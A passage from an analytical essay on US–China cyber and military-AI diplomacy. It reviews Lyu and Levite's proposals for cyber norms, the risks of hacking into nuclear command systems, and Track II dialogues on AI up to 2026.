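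Cyber disputes also spread to trade this way. The same equipment carries ordinary business and sensitive communications, so one country's precaution looks to the other like protectionism or worse. When Washington keeps Huawei out, Beijing concludes that it needs its own technology, and Washington then sees that drive for self-sufficiency as a threat. Lyu and Levite expected Chinese companies to lose markets and Western customers to have fewer and more expensive suppliers.

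Misreadings on both sides make the problem worse. In their long study, Levite and Lyu describe a rumour in China that the American repeal of net neutrality, a domestic rule about how internet providers treat traffic, would authorise cyber attacks on China. Americans saw early drafts of China's cybersecurity law as a way to obtain foreign companies' source code and encryption.

### What they proposed, and what came of it

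The three articles of early 2019 contain a long list of proposals. The main ones, with their fate so far, are these:

- Levite and Lyu wanted the two governments to exchange official definitions of terms such as "cyber attack" and "cyber weapon", and later to agree on shared ones. A Russian–American group had published a glossary in 2011. Washington and Beijing have announced nothing similar for cyberspace, and the nearest thing is the unofficial glossary of AI terms from Kahl's dialogue.
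- They wanted certain targets put off limits, including critical infrastructure, financial data and nuclear command systems, and restraint in launching preemptive attacks. Volt Typhoon suggests that China has not treated infrastructure this way. Lyu took the nuclear part further in her 2021 joint study.
- Writing alone, Lyu proposed using the defence ministries' telephone link in cyber crises. She also wanted the militaries to brief each other on cyber doctrine and invite each other to observe cyber exercises, extending a 2014 memorandum on notifying major military activities.
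- She asked for talks on rules against operations like Stuxnet and "Left of Launch", an effort to disable North Korean missiles by cyber means, and on weapons that can destroy themselves after use. Neither government has announced such rules. Both of her examples are operations usually attributed to the United States, which would not have made the idea easier to sell in Washington.
- She and Levite wanted a clearer definition of commercial espionage. Burke was still describing the lack of one as a problem in 2021.
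- They also wanted both countries to renounce tampering with exported products and to recognise each other's security certificates, so that certified equipment could compete for commercial contracts in both markets. Policy went the other way, towards what the Trump administration called a "clean network" without Chinese suppliers.

The two countries have made the most progress on channels for handling incidents, and only recently. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyber attacks (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). At the summit, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). China's one-page statement gave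 few details. These measures are similar in aim to what Lyu wanted, though a channel for AI incidents may not cover ordinary hacking.

The boldest proposal was a "cyber quid pro quo" in which the United States would recognise, without endorsing, China's right to monitor its own internet. In return, China would accept that the United States applies its own idea of cybersecurity and self-defence in peace and war. China would also do far more to stop anyone from attacking the United States from Chinese territory, and would accept that the rules for other weapons apply to cyber weapons in wartime.

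China already monitors its internet, so the US would seem to give up little in the bargain. A president would still find it hard to sign, because Americans see China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" as a licence to censor and to shut out American companies. China would concede more in practice, because it would have to police hackers, possibly including some who work for it, and give up much of its objection to American military doctrine. It is striking that Lyu put her name to these terms, at least in English.

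Levite and Lyu thought only the two presidents could strike such a bargain, but presidents have had other priorities. CNAS (2025) complained that Trump appeared not to have raised hacking with Xi in autumn 2025, weeks after news broke of a long Chinese intrusion into F5, a security supplier to US agencies.

### Doubts in 2020

By 2020 Lyu was less hopeful about common rules. In January 2019 she had written that the two countries' shared interests in cyberspace generally outweighed their differences. In a November 2020 interview with The Wire China, she said that they cared about the same things but ranked the dangers differently. They disagreed over whether personal data or political stability matters most, and they meant different things by protecting critical infrastructure. The American priority was to defend it against cyber attacks, while China's was to stop relying on foreign suppliers.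 As a result, she said, they could not find "real common ground" for rules.

This seems right, and it explains why the UN norms help the two countries so little. A ban on attacking power grids addresses America's first worry but does little for China's. A guarantee of chip supplies would address China's worry but do little for America's, and it would require Washington to give up a source of leverage. They could still trade concessions, as in the quid pro quo, but such deals need more trust than a rule that serves both sides equally.

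In an exchange that August on the TikTok and WeChat bans, Jon Bateman and Lyu agreed that technology could threaten national security, but Lyu argued that governments harmed themselves by treating every cyber issue as a national security threat. She would have limited that label to critical infrastructure, data vital to national security, and a third group that included cyber terrorism, crises and military superiority in cyberspace. For other issues, she argued, better detection and quicker recovery would cost less than trying to stop every attack. She predicted that the bans would push China towards self-sufficiency and splinter the internet, and cited a survey in which Chinese phone users preferred WeChat to an iPhone by twenty to one.

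Bateman also thought the bans could lead to a severe split, but pointed out that Beijing had long restricted American technology companies. Lyu's categories exclude most uses of a video app but not Huawei, because her first test for critical infrastructure is whether its components are trustworthy, and Washington doubted that Huawei's were. According to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, American courts later overturned both bans, partly on free-speech grounds.

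The pandemic gave her and Levite another way to argue for cooperation. In April 2020, *Travails of an Interconnected World* (Levite and Lyu, 2020) compared malware to a contagious disease. Both are hard to detect, keep changing and spread through ordinary contact. Networks may be even more exposed than people, because data crosses the world almost instantly and much of it depends on a few products, such as Windows and three large cloud services. The WannaCry malware encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries within hours.

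They drew three lessons. Small failures can cascade through a connected world. Governments react to a crisis by looking after themselves and holding back information. Institutions plan for direct damage but not for its knock-on effects, such as a power cut disabling the digital services people fall back on. They criticized China for delaying its report of the outbreak and sharing information sparingly, and the Trump administration for diverting medical supplies from other buyers. Lyu, a retired PLA colonel, signed the criticism of China in April 2020, which is better evidence of her independence than most of what she wrote about cyber strategy.

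They recommended stronger defences at home and more cooperation abroad, through existing bodies such as the UN groups and the network of national CERTs. The analogy between malware and disease supports the first recommendation better than the second. They admitted that a disease does more immediate human harm, and that victims of hacking often cannot tell who did it or why. But they gave little attention to the most important difference, which is that malware has an author, possibly one of the governments they want to cooperate. All countries gain from learning about a new virus, but a state keeping a software flaw for its own use loses something by reporting it. WannaCry, for example, spread with a tool leaked from the NSA.

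Levite and Lyu did not expect much soon. A new agreement that went further than the one of 2015 seemed to them "almost utopian".

### If the other side cheats

Critics of restraint say that one side may keep its promise while the other secretly breaks it. Levite and Lyu conceded much of this in 2019, when they wrote that verifying commitments in cyberspace is "anywhere between difficult to impossible". Cyber weapons are harder to inspect than missiles because they are mostly invisible and often have civilian uses. The vague terms of the 2015 agreement, for example, made breaches hard to prove. Bateman called existing agreements "vague and underenforced" and concluded that deterrence was necessary. SC Media reported that by 2023 Google's security experts were saying Chinese hackers had never stopped targeting American businesses and had become more aggressive.

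Lyu replied that restraint is still less risky than "being dragged into an unintended cyber conflict". The long study partly supports this. Each side has a reason to strike early in a crisis over Taiwan, America to protect its deployments and China to delay them. Each may also mistake spying on a military network for the start of an attack.

Her reply is persuasive about restraint in sabotage but not about restraint in entering networks. If the United States promises not to sabotage Chinese power stations in peacetime, it gives up little. It would probably notice if China sabotaged American ones, so cheating would gain China little time, and America could retaliate. If the United States instead promises to stay out of Chinese networks, it loses intelligence every day and may never learn whether China is doing the same, so this promise depends much more on trusting China. Lyu asked for both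 kinds of restraint, since defend forward mostly means getting into other people's networks early. She weighs a small chance of disaster against the lost intelligence without estimating either, and it is hard to see how anyone outside the two governments could.

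## Unofficial dialogue, nuclear command systems and military AI

By 2020 Lyu had lost much of her hope for common rules in cyberspace, but she still thought the US and Chinese militaries could keep an accident from turning into a war. She told The Wire China that they worked together quite well because both had recognised that a misunderstanding could start a fight. She thought their existing telephone link and memorandums, including one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, were not enough. She wanted hotlines that work at all hours, a revival of the lapsed military talks, and room for think tanks to work through scenarios.

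Lyu considered the Taiwan Strait the riskiest place for the two militaries, but thought the South China Sea deserved more attention. China fears that America wants to confine it behind the first island chain, which runs from Japan to Borneo, while Americans fear that China wants to push them out of the area. *U.S., China Should Pursue Peace, Not Military Brinkmanship* (Lyu, 2020), published in Defense One that May, had described how a clash might start. The PLA said it had expelled an American destroyer from waters near the Paracel Islands, and the US Navy responded by sending a second ship. The pandemic had also led both militaries to cancel exercises and quarantine troops, which Lyu thought would make collisions more likely. She worried that hostile public opinion, and the conspiracy stories about the virus that leaders in both countries were spreading, would lead pilots and commanders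 to misread an encounter.

Her concern about accidents is reasonable, but she gave no evidence that public opinion affects how pilots fly. Cancelled exercises also reduce the chances of a collision. She proposed a better hotline, agreed principles for handling crises, clearer red lines and joint help for Asian countries fighting the virus.

In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused. Adam Segal, an American expert on cyber policy, had described similar problems in Kim's *Enhancing US-China Strategic Stability in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2021), a collection of parallel essays by Chinese and American experts. Lyu wrote the Chinese essay on cyberspace and Segal the American one. Segal noted that China had cancelled a military dialogue in 2014 to protest against the indictment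 of five PLA officers, and that a cybercrime hotline from 2016 seems to have been just a dedicated email address. Lyu's round-the-clock hotline would fix the technical problem, but Beijing could still refuse to talk to show displeasure, which tends to happen when talking matters most.

### How spying can look like an attack

A misunderstanding would be most dangerous if it involved nuclear weapons, and Lyu's 2021 study with George Perkovich, Ariel Levite and four Chinese scholars is about this danger. Levite and colleagues define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as all the information and telecommunications systems that support nuclear forces and decisions about using them. These include early-warning radars and satellites, command posts, the links between them, and their power supply.

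Nuclear-armed states have good reasons to spy on a rival's NC3. A hacker inside the network might see preparations for an attack, or find reassuring signs that there are none. But, as one experienced operator told the researchers, "when you are in, you are in", and a hacker needs much the same access to copy data as to shut the system down.

The country that discovers the intruder cannot tell the motive from the break-in alone. Its officials have to work out quickly whether they are dealing with a malfunction or an attack, who is responsible, and whether anyone has altered the data. Even long investigations rarely answer all these questions. In a crisis, officials may fear that the intruder is about to cut them off from their missiles, and feel pressure to launch them while they still can.

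Differences between the two countries add to the danger. China has far fewer nuclear weapons and considers itself weaker in cyberspace, so it might take any intrusion as the start of an American attempt to disarm it. It may also underestimate how alarmed American officials might be to find Chinese hackers spying on their nuclear systems, because Chinese experts assume Washington knows that China could not destroy the American arsenal and has no intention of trying.

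In her own essay in Kim, Lyu makes the related point that China, because it sees itself as far behind, assumes the United States can easily tell Chinese spying from a Chinese attack. This is one of her most useful observations, since it identifies a mistake that Chinese planners could make in good faith. She also explains why cyber and nuclear specialists misjudge each other. Nuclear deterrence depends on clear signals, while cyber security involves constantly breaking into a rival's networks to learn about the rival's capabilities. People who do this routinely may not realise how it looks to someone guarding nuclear missiles.

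### A scenario

Levite and colleagues describe four types of dangerous situation:

- A country spies inside the core of its rival's NC3.
- It spies on systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, perhaps without knowing about the nuclear part.
- It attacks such shared systems to weaken conventional forces, and affects nuclear forces by accident.
- Suspicion and fear lead a government to mistake a technical fault or human error for a cyber attack.

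They give enough facts to construct an example of spying on a shared system, though they don't tell any of these scenarios as a full story. Suppose China and the United States are close to fighting over Taiwan. American hackers enter a network belonging to the PLA Rocket Force to find out where its conventional missiles are going. The Rocket Force also operates nuclear missiles and may control both kinds through the same system. Chinese technicians find the malware but can't tell what it is for. Their superiors remember that the United States has used cyber operations against North Korean missiles, and suspect that China's nuclear missiles are the next target. They disperse the missiles and fit warheads to them. American satellites detect this, and officials in Washington conclude that China is preparing to launch. Both governments have acted defensively, but they are now in a nuclear crisis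 that neither wanted.

Each step is plausible, but the study does not estimate how likely the whole chain is, and there is no publicly known case of it. Segal mentions growing doubt in the academic literature that cyber operations are especially likely to escalate. Levite and colleagues concede that an intrusion might make its victim more cautious, because a government that doubts its weapons will work has less reason to threaten anyone with them. This is partly why militaries don't want to give up such operations. The case for precautions is still strong, since a nuclear war would be so destructive and some precautions have few drawbacks.

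China's nuclear build-up has changed the problem since 2021. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024, up from the low 200s in 2020. A larger force is harder to disarm, which gives Beijing less reason to panic over malware. But the Pentagon believes China is working towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

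### How the two teams worked

Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies began the project in 2017, the year before Lyu came to Washington. The experts first made sure both governments would welcome it, although neither promised to endorse the findings. The two teams met six times in Washington, Beijing and Shanghai and held more than ten online seminars. They used only public information so officials could later discuss the text without revealing secrets. They finished the draft in English, then both teams translated and checked it word by word.

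They also consulted people with closer knowledge of the two militaries. The American advisers included a former deputy commander of Cyber Command. The Chinese advisers included two professors from the PLA's National Defense University and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

All seven authors signed the same text, but it reports many disagreements between "Chinese" and "American" participants. Lyu was a Chinese member of the American team, so these labels don't show which side she took.

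### What they recommended

Levite and colleagues made some firm recommendations and put forward other ideas for discussion:

- Each government should review its cyber operations for likely foreign reactions, technical side effects, control by the chain of command, the intelligence it would lose if caught, and legality.
- Each should make its own NC3 harder to disrupt, for example by isolating networks and adding backup power and communications. China could also reassure the United States that it will not keep warheads on its missiles, launch on warning or let local commanders decide to fire.
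- The two countries could promise not to hack into the core of each other's NC3. They could agree on a general description of the core, or each could give the other a list of forbidden systems. Alternatively, each could keep its list secret and complain when it found an intruder, who would then be expected to leave.
- Only leaders with the authority to order a nuclear strike should be able to order an attack on nuclear systems, including a cyber attack.
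- The two countries could agree not to target satellites that nuclear forces depend on, such as those that give early warning.
- Each could control hackers who work for it, operate from its territory or use tools it developed, and restrain its allies.
- They should open official talks on cyber risks to NC3, after each has run its own exercises and briefed its leaders. They could use the existing military hotline and revive the dialogue between their joint staffs, which had stopped in 2018.

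The promise to stay out of core systems caused the sharpest disagreement. Chinese participants generally welcomed it. American experts found it "either inadvisable or impractical", because they assumed that China would start any war, wanted to be able to disrupt its missiles and doubted that it would keep its word. The Americans were keen on a promise to control other hackers, which the Chinese doubted was feasible. Each side seems to have preferred the promise that would restrict it less. The Chinese participants doubted that China could attack American NC3 effectively anyway, so staying out would have meant giving up little.

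Complaining to an intruder looks like the most practical version, because neither country has to reveal its list in advance. But the intruder learns from the complaint that its methods have failed and that the system is important.

Some of the other measures don't need an agreement. In *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (Perkovich and Levite, 2021), a companion article without Lyu's byline, her two Carnegie colleagues urged each country to act without waiting for the other. This is good advice for reviewing operations, because a government that stops its own hackers from accidentally entering a nuclear network is safer even if its rival does nothing.

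The two sides also disagreed about where to begin. The Chinese wanted to build trust first, and saw American questions about their capabilities as another form of spying. The Americans thought trust would come from concrete actions, and wanted China to start by admitting it had offensive cyber forces.

In her own essay, Lyu leans towards the Chinese view. She puts building trust first and says that in cyberspace countries can be open about their intentions but not about numbers of weapons and forces. But intentions are easier to misstate than numbers. She adds that Chinese academics do not expect China to strike first or target critical civilian infrastructure. Volt Typhoon has since made that assurance harder for Americans to accept. She suggests finding a qualified person or institution to check that both countries keep their promises, but doesn't say whom both would accept or how the checker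 would get access to such secret networks. Her other practical proposals are close to Segal's. Both want a crisis line for cyber incidents and restraint about entering nuclear command systems, which suggests that experts can agree on these measures even when they disagree about who is to blame.

### What she has said about AI

Lyu herself is known to have commented on artificial intelligence only once, in 2020, when she said that China was "doing great at 5G and artificial intelligence".

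The 2021 study has a few short passages on AI. Lyu and her co-authors warned that adding AI to NC3 could make the systems harder for their operators to understand and increase the chance that someone would mistake a fault for an attack. They also feared that a government that lost confidence in its NC3 might give AI a larger role in analysis and decisions. They cited Dead Hand as an example of how a measure meant to make nuclear forces more resilient can create new dangers. Moscow developed that system during the Cold War to launch nuclear weapons automatically in extreme circumstances. The seven authors made these statements jointly, and nothing shows which of them wrote the passages.

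Lyu's essay in Kim's collection does not mention AI. The collection covers AI in a separate pair of essays, and Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote the Chinese one. Lyu has no known article, speech or interview, in Chinese or English, on military AI or lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), so her views on them are unknown.

In October 2023, HD and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a meeting on AI security. CISS (2023) lists Lyu among the participants as HD's regional director for Northeast Asia, but reports nothing she said. Two of her HD colleagues, Adam Cooper and Netta Goussac, argued at the meeting for a dialogue on the risks of military AI.

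### HD's draft code of conduct

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) had also organised a two-year consultation on what limits countries might accept on military AI. *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* introduces the resulting draft code. The participants were academics and former officials from China, the United States, Europe and Latin America, with experience in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. Some had attended the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where delegates tend to repeat their governments' positions. HD wanted to see whether the participants could agree on more in private, before AI-enabled systems became too common to restrict. The draft covers weapons and related military systems with significant AI components, so it is broader than a ban on autonomous weapons.

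It is less clear how much the participants agreed on. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) announced the draft in *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, which reports that experts agreed that "considering restrictions" like those in the code could make the systems safer and reduce the risk of accidental use or escalation. That is weaker than agreeing to the restrictions, and the announcement does not specify which ones they disputed. Neither the announcement nor the draft is dated, so it is unclear how much of the consultation took place before Lyu joined HD in 2021. Neither mentions her, and there is no evidence that she had any part in it.

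### China's official position

China supports limits on military AI in general terms. Its 2025 submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, says that humans must control weapons systems and bear final responsibility for them, and that major powers should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage.

China has been more specific about LAWS. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it listed five basic characteristics of such weapons. They are lethal, they operate with no human control from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of circumstances or targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. That year, China also said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

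Critics object that this definition would ban almost nothing. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside the definition. China later added that other autonomous weapons should remain under human control, which covers more systems but leaves each government to decide how much control is enough.

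Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told an audience at Tsinghua that a major global convention was unlikely in the short term, so governments and industry should turn to practical dialogue, according to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*.

### Talks on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays from CISS. An earlier dialogue between the two governments first met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons.

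The unofficial talks have been steadier. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI and international security since October 2019, through three changes of American policy towards China. Xiao Qian of CISS says experts in Track II talks have discussed loss of control over AI, cyber attacks and biological risks. She warns that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. In 2021, Lyu and her co-authors described the same problem with hacking.

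Her colleague Sun Chenghao thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic, partly because AI might bring benefits there, and would rather look for red lines both countries can accept. He also advises them to build on principles they already share instead of rushing into detailed military talks. That is more cautious than Lyu's call for the militaries to resume their dialogues, although she was talking about crises in general, not AI.

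CISS and HD held a parallel series of four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one of their scenarios, in which a military AI system that advises commanders misidentifies a civilian ship. The experts discussed poor training data, people's tendency to trust the machine, and the lack of agreed procedures for countries to contact each other after such an incident. They recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave time for human judgement. Lyu had recommended similar scenario work in 2020, but the summary does not name the participants, so it is unclear whether she was involved.

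### Do the talks reach the PLA?

Much of what experts say in these meetings may not reach the people who command the PLA. The participants in the China–Europe talks recommended inviting officials from defence and foreign policy institutions as observers, which suggests that too few had attended. CISS names China's foreign, science and finance ministries among those that commission its research, but not the defence ministry. Many of the same people also attend repeatedly. Lu Chuanying, for example, co-wrote the 2021 study, attended the 2023 meeting with HD and contributed to the 2026 collection. Familiarity helps experts speak frankly, but they can agree with one another for years without persuading PLA commanders.

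Some of the Chinese experts, however, are already close to the military. The National Defense University professors who advised the 2021 study teach at a PLA institution, and the advisers from the nuclear weapons academy know the systems at risk. Sun adds that Track II talks can build a consensus among experts that officials use later, so the talks may be worthwhile even if no commander hears about them at the time.

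Unofficial dialogue may have contributed to the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, since Lyu and her co-authors had warned about AI in nuclear command three years earlier. But nobody has shown that the experts' work led to the agreement, and neither government has publicly promised to keep its hackers out of the other's nuclear command, control and communications systems. Access to the PLA therefore doesn't guarantee influence over it. The memorandum on crisis communications that the two countries agreed to sign in September 2026 would commit the PLA, which no Track II meeting can do.
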